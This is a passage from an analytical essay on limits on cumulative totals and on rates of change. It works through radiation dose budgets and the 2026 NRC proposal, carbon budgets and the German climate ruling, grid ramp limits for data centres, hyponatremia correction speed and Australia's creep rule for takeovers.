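Smoking could also explain the result, but INWORKS has no record of who smoked. Richardson and colleagues tested this indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the slope fell only slightly, to 46% per gray. Deaths from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low-dose radiation is not known to cause, showed little relation to dose. Leaving out cancers linked to asbestos also made little difference. The slope was 122% per gray among people hired from 1958 onwards and 20% among those hired earlier, when badges were less accurate, so poor early records do not explain the result.

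Other studies leave the size of the effect less certain. Haylock, Gillies and colleagues (2018), in *Cancer mortality and incidence following external occupational radiation exposure*, found a rise of 28% per sievert among 167,003 British workers, many of whom are also in INWORKS. At the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, the rise per sievert was a quarter to a third of that in INWORKS, although doses there were high and poorly measured. An earlier study of 15 countries found a rise of 97% per sievert, but *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* notes that the result was no longer statistically significant after researchers excluded Canadian workers with uncertain doses.

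INWORKS also casts doubt on the ICRP's practice of halving the risk for slow exposure. CNSC's *INWORKS*, a comparison by Canada's nuclear regulator, puts the most recent estimate for bomb survivors at 44% per gray, slightly below the 52% for nuclear workers, who received their doses over years. A 52% rise on a 20% baseline is roughly 10 percentage points per gray, twice the ICRP's 5%. If that were the true β, the ICRP's 900 mSv would carry a risk of about 9%, and the budget would have to be halved to bring the risk back to 4.5%.

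Critics of the linear model point out that cells repair damaged DNA and may respond differently at low doses, so a straight line drawn down from high doses could exaggerate the risk. Some also argue for hormesis, the idea that a little radiation is beneficial. In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the model and sought changes that included doubling the workers' limit to 100 mSv a year. The evidence for hormesis is weak. *Overview of Biological, Epidemiological, and Clinical Evidence of Radiation Hormesis* cites lower cancer rates in places with high natural radiation, but notes that many of these places are at high altitude and have cleaner air. It also describes low cancer mortality around a radon spa at Misasa in Japan, but a later study there found no difference between people in high-radon and low-radon homes.

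The NRC rejected the petitions in 2021 because no authoritative scientific body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. It answered the argument from repair by saying that a threshold would require repair to work perfectly at low doses, whereas cells' defences are efficient but can fail. It also cited *Issues in Interpreting Epidemiologic Studies* (2020), an analysis of low-dose data, which concludes that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. According to the ICRP, estimates from human data already include whatever effect repair has.

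On this evidence, a budget is the right kind of limit for workers' doses in the tens of millisieverts and above. How large the budget should be is less certain, because plausible values of β differ by a factor of two or more. For smaller doses, the linear model is a cautious assumption that current data can neither confirm nor refute.

### The US review of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC, through Executive Order 14300, to reconsider the linear model and ALARA and to consider "determinate" limits, under which a dose below the limit would need no further justification. The NRC published the resulting proposal in July 2026. It would be the most significant revision of the agency's radiation standards since 1991, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

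The NRC kept the linear model. It found no suitable alternative and no scientific basis for a cancer threshold, so it rejected determinate limits for cancer risk. The general annual limits stay at 50 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. But the NRC would replace ALARA with set measures for operators to take as expected doses rise, such as training workers above 1 mSv a year and monitoring individuals above 5 mSv. Under planned guidance, an operator could decline further protection that costs more than $5,200 per rem avoided.

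The NRC argues that ALARA has lost its focus on what is reasonable and that operators now feel obliged to reduce doses whenever they can, at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. It estimates that the whole proposal would save industry about $9.5 million a year. NRC chairman Ho Nieh told McDermott (2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*) that he expects little change at large existing reactors, but that clearer rules could help companies design new, smaller ones faster.

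The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* points out that the NRC reaffirmed the science behind ALARA while proposing to abolish the rule. The limit alone would permit 2,250 mSv over a career, and if the linear model is right, doses below the limit still carry risk. The NRC expects the remaining rules and industry practice to keep doses low, and McDermott reports that it considers the limits well below levels associated with health effects. That view is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, which found that cancer deaths increased with dose among workers whose career totals were below 50 mGy, about one year's dose at the US limit.

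Because it treats the total as what matters, the NRC would also let workers use allowance left over from earlier years, up to 100 mSv in one year and 250 mSv over five. This rule has the same structure as the ICRP's, but twice the annual maximum and two and a half times the five-year total. A worker with no dose in the previous four years could receive 100 mSv both this year and next. If every five-year total stayed within 250 mSv, the 45-year maximum would still be 2,250 mSv.

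The NRC would also delete a limit of 0.02 mSv in any hour for places open to the public. It reasons that someone could receive the whole annual allowance of 1 mSv at once with minimal effect on safety, so a separate limit on the dose rate adds nothing. The linear model supports this for small doses, but the reasoning would not hold for doses large enough to damage tissue, where the rate matters.

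The US Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA from its own rules, which cover its reactors and those run by some contractors. The NRC's version of this change was still a proposal in late August 2026 (Brumfiel, 2026, *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*). The American Institute of Physics reported that final rules were due in November.

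## Sharing out a total: carbon budgets

A lifetime dose limit applies to one worker, and an employer can enforce it by moving that worker to another job. The carbon budget limits how much carbon dioxide (CO₂) all of humanity may still emit if warming is to stay below a chosen level. Both totals come from dividing an acceptable amount of harm by the harm per unit of dose or emissions. Dividing the carbon total among countries and decades is harder than calculating it, because no authority can make that division for the whole world.

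### Why warming follows the total

Long-term warming from CO₂ is almost proportional to the total CO₂ that people have emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a central estimate of 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes (gigatonnes, or Gt) of CO₂.

The relation is nearly linear because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO₂ in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. After emissions stop, the oceans keep absorbing CO₂, which tends to cool the planet, but they are also still warming in response to past emissions. These effects also roughly balance, and on the central estimate the temperature stays roughly constant for decades. In the recovery model used earlier, k is close to zero for the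 warming, even though some of the gas leaves the air.

The remaining budget B is

B = (L − H − N − Z) / κ − F.

The values below are the ones that Forster and colleagues use for a limit of 1.5°C above the average for 1850–1900.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | Warming limit | 1.5°C |
| H | Human-caused warming so far (average for 2016–2025) | 1.24°C |
| N | Future warming from other gases and from particles in the air | 0.10°C |
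| Z | Further warming from past CO₂ after emissions stop | 0°C |
| κ | Warming per 1,000 Gt of CO₂ | 0.45°C |
| F | Feedbacks that the other terms miss, such as thawing permafrost | 7 Gt |

The top line is 0.16°C. Dividing by κ gives 356 Gt, and subtracting F leaves 349 Gt. Because H is a ten-year average, this budget starts at the midpoint of the decade, the beginning of 2021. The world emitted 213 Gt between then and the end of 2025, which leaves 136 Gt. The published figure is 130 Gt, and the difference is presumably due to rounding in the inputs above.

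An error of 0.1°C in H or N would change the result by 222 Gt, more than the whole remaining budget, and the likely range for H is 1.0°C to 1.5°C. N depends on policy as well as physics. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by four-fifths. Cutting sulphur dioxide adds to warming, because the particles it forms reflect sunlight. The CO₂ budget could be about 200 Gt larger or smaller, depending on how far emissions other than CO₂ fall.

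### Years left and the choice of odds

At 2025 emissions of about 42 Gt a year, a budget of 130 Gt would last a little over three years from the start of 2026. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) puts the remaining budget at 150 Gt and projects record emissions of 43.3 Gt for 2026. At that rate, that budget would last about three and a half years.

The 130 Gt budget gives only an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. The table gives Forster and colleagues' estimates for different temperature limits and odds, with the number of years each budget would last at 42 Gt a year in brackets.

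| Warming limit | 33% chance | 50% chance | 67% chance | 83% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 210 Gt (5.0) | 130 Gt (3.1) | 80 Gt (1.9) | 30 Gt (0.7) | 10 Gt (0.2) |
| 1.7°C | 650 Gt (15.5) | 500 Gt (11.9) | 390 Gt (9.3) | 300 Gt (7.1) | 250 Gt (6.0) |
| 2.0°C | 1,310 Gt (31.2) | 1,050 Gt (25.0) | 860 Gt (20.5) | 690 Gt (16.4) | 600 Gt (14.3) |

These budgets start in January 2026, so the two smallest have already run out. As with acceptable risk in radiation protection, scientists can supply the table but cannot say which column a government should choose. The choice matters most when little of the budget is left. Going from a 50% to an 83% chance cuts the 2°C budget by about a third, but it cuts the 1.5°C budget by more than three-quarters, because κ affects only the first part of the sum. If κ were 0.64°C instead of 0.45°C, the 356 Gt would shrink to 250 Gt, but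 the deduction for feedbacks and recent emissions would still be 220 Gt.

The odds account for uncertainty about κ but not about the warming from other gases or the warming after emissions stop. When Forster and colleagues include these uncertainties, some budgets for a high chance of staying within a low limit become negative, which would mean that the world had already emitted too much.

New research can change the estimated budget as much as emissions do. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, estimated a 1.5°C budget of about 500 Gt from the start of 2020. The estimate is now 130 Gt. Emissions account for about 250 Gt of the drop, and most of the other 120 Gt or so was cut because better models showed that cleaner air would expose more warming. Over the past year the estimate stayed at 130 Gt despite 42 Gt of emissions, because human-caused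 warming had risen less than expected, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026).

A government that tied its law directly to the latest estimate would therefore have to rewrite the law every year. Businesses deciding whether to build a power station or a steelworks need figures that hold for longer.

### Five-year budgets in British law

Britain's *Climate Change Act 2008* requires the Secretary of State to set a budget for each five-year period and to keep the country's net emissions within it. The government must set each budget twelve years before the period starts. The independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level. The government may depart from this advice if it explains why, but Evans (2026) reports in *How UK's seventh carbon budget will deliver '£865bn' in economic benefits* that no government has ever done so.

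The budgets cover all greenhouse gases, converted into the amount of CO₂ that would have the same warming effect. The figures below, in millions of tonnes (Mt), come from the government's guidance page *Carbon Budgets*.

| Budget | Period | Limit (Mt) | Limit per year (Mt) | Unused (Mt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | 36 |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | 384 |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | 391 |
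| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | – |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | – |
| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | – |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | – |

Parliament passed the seventh budget into law on 24 June 2026, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). The budget requires emissions to be about 87% below their 1990 level.

The seven budgets add up to 13.5 Gt over 35 years, but nobody set that total first and then divided it up. Each budget is a step towards a target for 2050, and the Committee also considers technology, the economy and the public finances when it recommends the budget's size. The first five budgets were steps towards an 80% cut by 2050. In 2019 the government raised the target to net zero, which means that removals must balance any remaining emissions. The stricter target explains the steep drop between the fifth budget and the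 sixth, even though the sixth is the first to include Britain's share of international flights and shipping.

What counts towards the total matters here too. The budgets leave out emissions from making the goods that Britain imports, so closing a British factory and buying its products from abroad would reduce the official count without necessarily reducing global emissions. Because the budgets limit net emissions, the government could also buy emission credits from other countries to meet them. Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* records that ministers told Parliament a 2026 order would ensure that Britain meets the fifth budget through cuts at home.

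### Carrying forward and borrowing

Near the end of a strict five-year budget, a government comfortably within its limit gains nothing legally from cutting further, and one slightly over may have to take expensive emergency measures to avoid a small breach. Section 17 of the *Climate Change Act 2008* addresses both problems by letting a government carry any unused amount forward to the next period, or borrow up to 1% of the next budget, which then shrinks by the amount borrowed. It could borrow at most 17 Mt from the fifth budget, for example, which is about two weeks of the emissions that the fourth allows. Before doing either, it must consult the devolved governments and take the Committee's advice.

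Without a limit on saving, the system resembles a token bucket that never overflows. This makes some sense for a pollutant that accumulates, because the date of emission hardly matters.

The third budget left a surplus of 391 Mt, roughly a year's emissions, and carrying it forward under the rule would have enlarged the fourth budget by a fifth. *UK emissions could rise by 15% if government uses 'surplus'* (Gabbatiss, 2024) reported that emissions could then have risen by around 15% from their level at the time. The enlarged budget would have allowed an average of 468 Mt a year, compared with actual emissions of 431 Mt a year during the third period, so Britain could have met its target while emitting more than before.

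The argument for carrying surpluses forward was that it would reward early action. A minister recalled in May 2024 that the government had called the option essential for this reason when Parliament debated the Act (Parallel Parliament, 2024). But the Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024) attributes most of this surplus to outside causes, notably the COVID-19 pandemic and an EU decision about the cap in its emissions trading scheme. The Committee had always recommended budgets on the assumption that nothing would be carried forward. Its interim chair, Piers Forster, gave the government "unequivocal" advice against carrying the surplus forward (Forster, *Advice on the Third Carbon Budget carry-over*).

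The government agreed and let the surplus lapse. It gave up little by doing so, since it expected to meet the fourth budget without it. The incentive argument remains sound for savings that result from effort, but the Act doesn't distinguish them from savings due to luck or an overly generous limit. A designer could cap the amount carried forward, as the token bucket does, or require the regulator to certify what caused the surplus.

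### Dividing the total among countries and generations

A country's share of the global carbon budget depends on the rule used to divide it. For example, a budget of 500 Gt gives an even chance of staying below 1.7°C. China produces 32% of global fossil emissions, so dividing this budget by current fossil emissions would give it 160 Gt. Dividing by population would give it about 85 Gt, because it has about 17% of the world's people. Counting past emissions would reduce the shares of countries that industrialised early. The disagreement over these rules is about fairness, so it can't be resolved by climate science.

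Germany's Federal Constitutional Court faced this problem in 2021. The country's climate law of 2019 required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030 and set annual amounts for each sector until then. For the years after 2030, it only required the government to set further amounts in 2025. A group of mostly young Germans, along with people from Bangladesh and Nepal, argued that the law violated their constitutional rights. The court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021) summarises the ruling.

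The court found that the law did not breach the state's duty to protect life and health, but it ruled for the complainants on the ground of freedom. Almost everything people do still causes some emissions, and the constitution requires the state to stop climate change eventually. Every tonne allowed now therefore leaves less for later, and if most of the budget were used up by 2030, the government might have to impose drastic restrictions on daily life. The court held that one generation may not consume much of the budget with little hardship to itself if this would leave the next with "a drastic reduction burden".

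A simple calculation shows how quickly delay increases that burden. If emissions fall in a straight line from e a year to zero over T years, the total is e·T/2, so a budget of B allows

T = 2B / e.

With 500 Gt and emissions of 42 Gt a year, the world has about 24 years to reach zero. If it waits five years before starting to cut, it uses 210 Gt and has about 14 years left. Every year of delay takes two years off the time for the transition. A cap on the total therefore doesn't prevent a dangerously fast change near the end. The court's main concern was the speed of that change, since people need time to develop new technology and new habits.

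The court accepted that a temperature limit can in principle be turned into a global budget and then into national ones. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021), some complainants had proposed a national budget of 3.465 Gt from 2020, based on Germany's share of world population. The emissions allowed until 2030 would use up most of a separate budget calculated by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, which advises the government. But the court considered such figures too uncertain to serve as an exact legal test. It left the 2030 target in place and only required parliament to make better provision, by the end of 2022, for the years after 2030.

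Buser (2021), in *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties and Intergenerational Equity*, calls the operative part of the decision "rather limited" for this reason. The criticism is fair, since the court recognised a budget without enforcing its size. But the global estimate has changed so much since 2020 that a court that enforced an exact national figure might soon have had to correct it. The court could defend requiring a plan under a wide range of estimates.

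The ruling also did not settle what Germany owes other countries. The court said it did not need to decide whether the state has a duty to protect people in Bangladesh and Nepal, because it would have found no violation even if that duty existed.

### When the budget is nearly spent

Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that pace it will pass 1.5°C around 2030. A government that wants to keep the 1.5°C target must therefore plan for an overshoot, after which people would lower the temperature by removing more CO₂ from the air than they emit.

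On the central estimate, lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would require removing about 222 Gt of CO2, more than five years of current emissions. The Global Carbon Project estimates that each year, newer removal methods, which exclude planting trees, offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions, or about 2 Mt. At that rate, removing 222 Gt would take about 100,000 years. New and restored forests remove far more, nearly 2 Gt a year, but permanent deforestation releases about twice that amount.

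The calculation also assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet by as much as emitting one warms it. Forster and colleagues consider this reasonable for a small overshoot but less so for a large one. Even if the temperature comes back down, a system may have tipped in the meantime, as the overshoot models described earlier show.

Plans that count on later removal also have the generational problem that the German court identified, because they allow emissions now and leave others to remove them later. Britain's plans rely partly on removal. Evans reports that the government puts less emphasis than the Committee on changing diets and limiting growth in flights, and so needs more removal technology. This is one reason the government estimates the net investment cost of meeting the seventh budget at about 1.2% of GDP, while the Committee's equivalent figure is 0.2%.

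A more basic objection is that no government breaks a law when the global budget runs out. The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a temperature goal but doesn't assign each country a number of tonnes, and each government can say that its own emissions make little difference. Total emissions are still at a record high, even though only a few years of the 1.5°C budget are left.

The German court held that a state cannot escape responsibility by pointing to emissions elsewhere. Because every country depends on the others, a state that fails to act gives the others a reason not to act. This is a good argument for a national duty, but it doesn't create a global duty.

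Defenders of carbon budgets can also point to binding national laws. In Britain, campaigners defeated two government delivery plans in the High Court, and the government had to produce a new one. Since Britain passed its Act, sixty other countries have adopted climate legislation. Growth in total CO₂ emissions slowed from 1.7% a year in the decade to 2015 to 0.3% in the decade to 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). Cheaper clean technology explains part of the slowdown, so it is hard to say how much the budgets contributed.

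A national budget also lasts only as long as parliament supports it. The 2008 Act passed by 463 votes to five, but in October 2025 the Conservative Party promised to repeal it if it won the next election (Ward, 2025, *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*). Every kind of budget carries the risk that its cap will be raised or abolished once it becomes costly.

Warming is nearly proportional to cumulative emissions, and this relation doesn't change at 1.5°C, so each tonne emitted afterwards adds about as much warming as the one before. A government that misses the 1.5°C budget can still aim for the 1.6°C one. At the start of 2026, the remaining budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.6°C was 320 Gt.

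## Setting a speed limit: power grids, patients and company takeovers

The German court objected to the sudden cuts that a nearly exhausted carbon budget would force on people, but it did not have to set a maximum rate of change. Grid operators, doctors and legislators have had to set one. The right maximum depends on how quickly something else can respond to the change, such as a reserve power station, a brain cell or a company's other shareholders. For delegation to AI, it would depend on oversight capacity, meaning how much AI work people can understand and check in a given time.

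### Inertia and the first seconds after a failure

A power grid stores almost no electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. The main buffer is the motion of turbines and generators, which spin in step with the grid's frequency, 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When a power station fails, the other machines cover the missing power for a few seconds by giving up some of their kinetic energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls too fast or too far, automatic protection disconnects generators and customers, and a blackout may follow.

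Let S be the total capacity of the machines, and let H be their inertia constant, the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply full output. The stored energy is then H·S. Energy of motion is proportional to the square of speed, so a 1% fall in frequency releases about 2% of it. If the grid runs at frequency f and suddenly loses an amount of power ΔP, the frequency therefore starts to fall at a rate of

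ΔP·f / (2·H·S).

Suppose a 50 Hz grid has 5,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of capacity, roughly 5,000 megawatts (MW), and an inertia constant H of 4 seconds. If it loses 500 MW, the frequency falls at 500 × 50 / (2 × 4 × 5,000) = 0.625 Hz a second. Suppose wind and solar farms then replace half the turbines. Most of these farms connect through electronics and add no inertia, so H drops to 2 seconds and the same loss makes the frequency fall at 1.25 Hz a second. If the grid's equipment can tolerate only 1 Hz a second, the grid could withstand this loss before the change but not after it.

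The formula also gives the largest loss that stays within the limit, which is 800 MW when H is 4 seconds and 400 MW when it is 2. An operator can therefore keep more turbines spinning, or enforce the speed limit with a level threshold by making sure that no single unit supplies more than 400 MW.

A slower fall in frequency gives reserves more time to start. At 0.625 Hz a second, the frequency takes 1.6 seconds to drop by 1 Hz, compared with 0.8 seconds at 1.25 Hz a second. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, divides the response into stages. In the first six seconds, the grid must stop the fall at or above 59.3 Hz, even after losing 2,750 MW. Reserves then stabilise the frequency over the rest of the first minute, and operators have 15 minutes to restore the balance.

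### Ramp limits for wind, solar and data centres

Ordinary changes in supply and demand are slower than failures, but they happen all day. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, sends new instructions to power stations every five minutes. Between instructions, a reserve called regulation covers any mismatch. If a grid has 100 MW of this reserve and nothing else changes, demand can rise unannounced by at most 20 MW a minute over the five minutes without exceeding the reserve.

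Grid operators set ramp limits, which cap how fast a power station may change its output or a large customer its demand. Alberta has a small grid, with average demand of about 10,200 MW and weak links to its neighbours. Safari, Hajian and colleagues (2026), in *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres*, put the fastest ramp that Alberta's reserves can absorb at 10 MW a minute. AESO, the grid operator, may hold a data centre to that rate whether its demand is rising or falling. A 450 MW data centre would then take 45 minutes to go from zero to full power.

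Alberta also requires wind and solar farms of 5 MW or more to be able to limit how fast their output rises. The rule covers only increases because a wind farm can hold back power when the wind picks up but, without storage, cannot replace the power it loses when the wind drops.

CAISO's *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026), from California's grid operator and local utilities, would let large loads change their demand by up to 20 MW a minute. The limit is intended partly to reduce how much reserve the operator has to buy and partly to keep the frequency within 0.036 Hz of normal. Larger deviations make generators across western North America respond automatically, which wears them out. The proposal also surveys other grids' rules for large loads, some of which appear below. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a list from an association of grid engineers, classes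 the Alberta, Southern Company and ATC rules as final.

| Grid | Limit on ramps | Limit on swings within seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Alberta (AESO) | 10 MW a minute | Guidelines to follow |
| California (CAISO, proposed) | 20 MW a minute, averaged over any 10 minutes | Not yet decided |
| US Southeast (Southern Company) | 20 MW a minute | 10 MW in 4–6 seconds |
| US Midwest (ATC) | 30 MW a minute for changes above 50 MW | 25 MW in 5 seconds |

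The two kinds of limit restrict different behaviour. Under a ten-minute average of 20 MW a minute, a data centre could add 200 MW in one second if it then stayed level for the rest of the ten minutes. A limit of 10 MW in five seconds would prevent that jump, but on its own it would allow a steady climb of 120 MW a minute.

As with token buckets, a limit on each user does not cap the combined total. In Alberta, one data centre ramping at 10 MW a minute uses all the capacity the reserves have to absorb changes, so two ramping together at that rate would exceed that capacity. AESO therefore also expects operators to agree on ramping plans with its control room.

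A data centre under a ramp limit can still start computing at full power if a battery covers the difference while its demand on the grid climbs. For a 450 MW start at 10 MW a minute, the battery has to supply about 170 MWh, and at 20 MW a minute, half as much. The ramp limit therefore determines how much the data centre spends on batteries and how much the grid spends on extra reserves.

These rules are recent. In November 2025, a US government laboratory found few technical standards for how American states enforce ramp rates (INL, 2025). The first national standards for data centres are due by 31 December 2026. The drafts leave out technical details that are still evolving or may differ between regions, according to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026). That makes sense for ramp limits, since a rate that is safe in one region may be too fast for a grid with smaller reserves.

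### Changes too fast for an operator

Some changes happen too fast for reserves to help. During AI training, chips alternate between heavy computing and short pauses to exchange results, and their power use can drop almost to idle and back within seconds. If these swings match the natural frequency of a nearby generator's shaft, they can twist the shaft back and forth and damage it. In *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement*, Zhang and Rose (2026) describe ERCOT's proposal to limit variation to 10 MW in any five seconds. They also warn that several sites may swing in step, so the total could still be too large. In the later wording, given in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), the limit applies only to swings that repeat between 0.1 and 55 times a second, the range that concerns ERCOT.

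Data centres can also disconnect from the grid all at once, because many switch to their own batteries or generators to protect their equipment when the voltage dips. Meier reports that on 22 July 2026, data centres on the network of the US utility Dominion cut their demand by about 3,800 MW after a fault, although the grid had cleared the fault as expected. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), from the body that writes North American reliability standards, warns that such events leave "little or no room for real-time responses".

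A ramp limit doesn't solve this problem, and California's proposal exempts automatic responses to faults. Grid operators instead require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. The Texas rule, set out in ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), has been in force since 1 August 2026. After a voltage dip within specified limits, it requires a data centre to return to at least 90% of its previous demand within two seconds of the voltage recovering. A grid may therefore require a data centre to spend most of an hour starting up, but to return within two seconds once the voltage recovers from a fault. After a fault, power stations are still producing the electricity that the data centre was using, so a slow return would prolong the mismatch between supply and demand.

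The Texas rule exempts data centres that were running by 14 November 2025, and many that had signed connection agreements by then, unless they later make major changes. An industry group for large electricity users argued that ERCOT had no authority over customers and asked it to replace "requirements" with "guidance". ERCOT kept the requirements, but exempt data centres can still drop off the grid. In California, CAISO's *Large loads* (2026) records that draft rules published on 30 October also included provisions on staying connected.

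### Low blood sodium

Doctors limit how fast they raise a patient's low blood sodium because brain cells need time to adapt. Blood normally contains about 135 to 145 millimoles of sodium per litre (mmol/L). When the level falls, water moves into brain cells and makes them swell. Over about two days, the cells release salts and other small molecules, which draws the water out again. If treatment then raises blood sodium quickly, the cells lose more water and shrink before they can replace those molecules, and the insulation around nerve fibres can break down. This injury, osmotic demyelination syndrome (ODS), can leave a patient unable to speak, swallow or move, and can be fatal.

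The starting sodium level is dangerous and the final level is healthy, but moving between them too fast does harm, much as in the rate-induced tipping described earlier. Doctors therefore limit how much sodium rises in a day. The Hospitalist's *Is the sodium correction rate in severe hyponatremia associated with mortality* gives the US guideline limits as 8 mmol/L a day for patients at high risk of ODS and 10 to 12 for others. (American sources use mEq/L, which is numerically the same for sodium.) At 8 a day, a patient who starts at 110 takes just over three days to reach 135.

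The limit depends on how well the patient can adapt. Malnutrition, alcoholism and liver disease increase the risk of ODS, so these patients need slower correction. If sodium has fallen within the past few hours, the brain has not yet adapted and can tolerate a faster rise. A daily limit also allows rapid correction in an emergency. If brain swelling causes seizures, doctors commonly raise sodium by 4 to 6 mmol/L within hours, which relieves the pressure and stays within the daily limit.

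### The case against slow correction

Since 2023, several studies have linked slow correction with more deaths:

- **Massachusetts.** A study of 3,000 patients with sodium below 120, admitted to two hospitals over 25 years, found more deaths in hospital among those whose sodium rose by less than 6 mmol/L a day. Patients corrected by more than 10 a day had shorter stays and somewhat lower mortality, NEJM Journal Watch reports.
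- **Pooled results.** A 2025 meta-analysis co-written by Michael Moritz, a kidney specialist, combined 16 cohort studies with 11,811 patients. Correction by at least 8 to 10 mmol/L a day went with 32 fewer deaths in hospital per 1,000 patients than slower correction, and with 221 fewer than very slow correction (below 4 to 6 a day). Moritz told UPMC, his hospital group, that too cautious an approach may raise mortality without improving safety.
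- **California.** The largest of the three, a 2026 study described in EBSCO's *Severe Hyponatremia*, covered 13,988 adults with a median age of 74. They had sodium of 120 or below and were treated at 21 hospitals between 2008 and 2023, according to MIMS's *Faster sodium correction prevents 90-day death, delayed neurologic events in hyponatremia patients* (2026). Faster correction went with a lower risk of death or delayed neurological problems within 90 days. The absolute benefit was larger for higher-risk patients, as Wong and Dowling (2026), in *Faster correction of severe hyponatremia reduces death and neurologic events*, point out.

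These studies compared patients after the fact rather than assigning correction speeds at random. Dali (2026), in *Faster Sodium Correction Linked to Lower Mortality in Severe Hyponatremia*, notes that the California study does not establish causation. *Revisiting New Data on the Mortality Benefit of Rapid Correction of Hyponatremia* traces claims in favour of fast correction back four decades and argues that referral bias distorted the older studies and confounding limits the newer ones.

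Confounding could produce a large difference even if speed had no effect. Sodium is often hard to correct in people with advanced heart or liver disease, who are also more likely to die. Suppose that 20% of these patients die and 5% of all others do, however fast their sodium is corrected. If they make up half of the slow group and a tenth of the fast group, mortality will be 12.5% in the slow group and 6.5% in the fast group. The gap of 60 deaths per 1,000 is almost twice the 32 in the meta-analysis. Researchers adjust for known illnesses, but hospital records don't fully show how sick a patient is.

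The size of the risk from fast correction also matters. In a Swedish study of 7,600 patients with sodium below 125, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch, about half were corrected faster than 8 mmol/L a day. Seven patients developed ODS, six of them in the faster half, a difference of about 1.3 cases per 1,000 patients. Even if speed explained only a tenth of the 32 deaths per 1,000, faster correction would prevent about three deaths for every 1.3 brain injuries it caused. However, doctors already take more care with patients at high risk of ODS, so injuries might become more common if they stopped.

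The evidence is therefore a good reason to avoid very slow correction, but a weaker reason to drop the limit for patients at high risk of ODS. A limit on speed alone can encourage excessive caution, because a doctor who wants to stay safely below 8 mmol/L a day may achieve only 4. A target range, with a minimum as well as a maximum, would address both risks. Harm from slow correction is also easier to overlook, because a death looks like the result of the patient's underlying illness, whereas a brain scan can reveal an injury from fast correction.

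### Creeping takeovers in Australia

Australia's Corporations Act 2001 limits how fast an investor may gain control of a company. An investor generally may not go above 20% of the votes in a listed company, or buy more when already above 20%, without making a takeover bid to the other shareholders or getting their approval. An exception in section 611, which lawyers call the creep rule, lets an investor who has held at least 19% for the past six months add up to 3 percentage points every six months. If V(t) is the investor's share of the votes after a purchase at time t,

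V(t) ≤ V(t − 6 months) + 3.

Because the six months are counted back from each purchase, an investor cannot buy 3 percentage points on the last day of one period and 3 more the next morning. The law also counts associates' votes together, so an investor cannot avoid the limit by splitting purchases among them.

An investor who reaches 20% and then buys as fast as the rule allows would progress as follows:

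| Months after reaching 20% | Share of votes | Power over the company |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23% | – |
| 12 | 26% | Can block changes that need 75% of votes cast, such as changes to the constitution |
| 30 | 35% | Can outvote everyone else if only half of the other shares vote |
| 60 | 50% | Can block any shareholder resolution |
| 66 | Up to 53% | Has a majority at any turnout |

The investor needs five years to reach 50%, but may gain control in half that time, because many shareholders don't vote and a simple majority of votes cast is enough to replace the directors.

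The delay gives the other shareholders time to notice and react. An investor with 5% or more must disclose each change of at least one percentage point, normally within two business days. Shareholders who dislike the investor can sell, and the board can look for a rival bidder. The slow pace also pushes anyone who wants control soon towards a bid in which every shareholder can sell.

The delay does not give shareholders a premium for control. Suppose a company has 100 million shares at $10 each. A bidder who already holds 20% and offers $13 for the rest would pay the other shareholders up to $240 million above the market price. An investor who creeps from 20% to 50% buys only 30 million shares and may pay no premium, unless the purchases push up the price. Shareholders who don't sell become a minority in a company that someone else controls.

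Response time alone does not explain the figure of 3 points. An Australian takeover bid may close after one month, so the law treats a month as enough time to consider an offer for the whole company. Five years is far longer, but the extra time helps only if someone uses it. Small shareholders have little reason to organise, and their ability to respond shrinks as the investor's stake grows. A rival needs 90% of the shares before it can force the remaining holders to sell, so an investor with more than 10% can already deny it full ownership, and few rivals would try to take over the company once that investor holds 35% or 40%.

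The creep rule therefore slows the transfer of control without preventing it. Under Britain's stricter Takeover Code, an investor with between 30% and 50% of the votes who buys any more shares must normally offer to buy out the other shareholders.

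## How limits on totals and speed stop working

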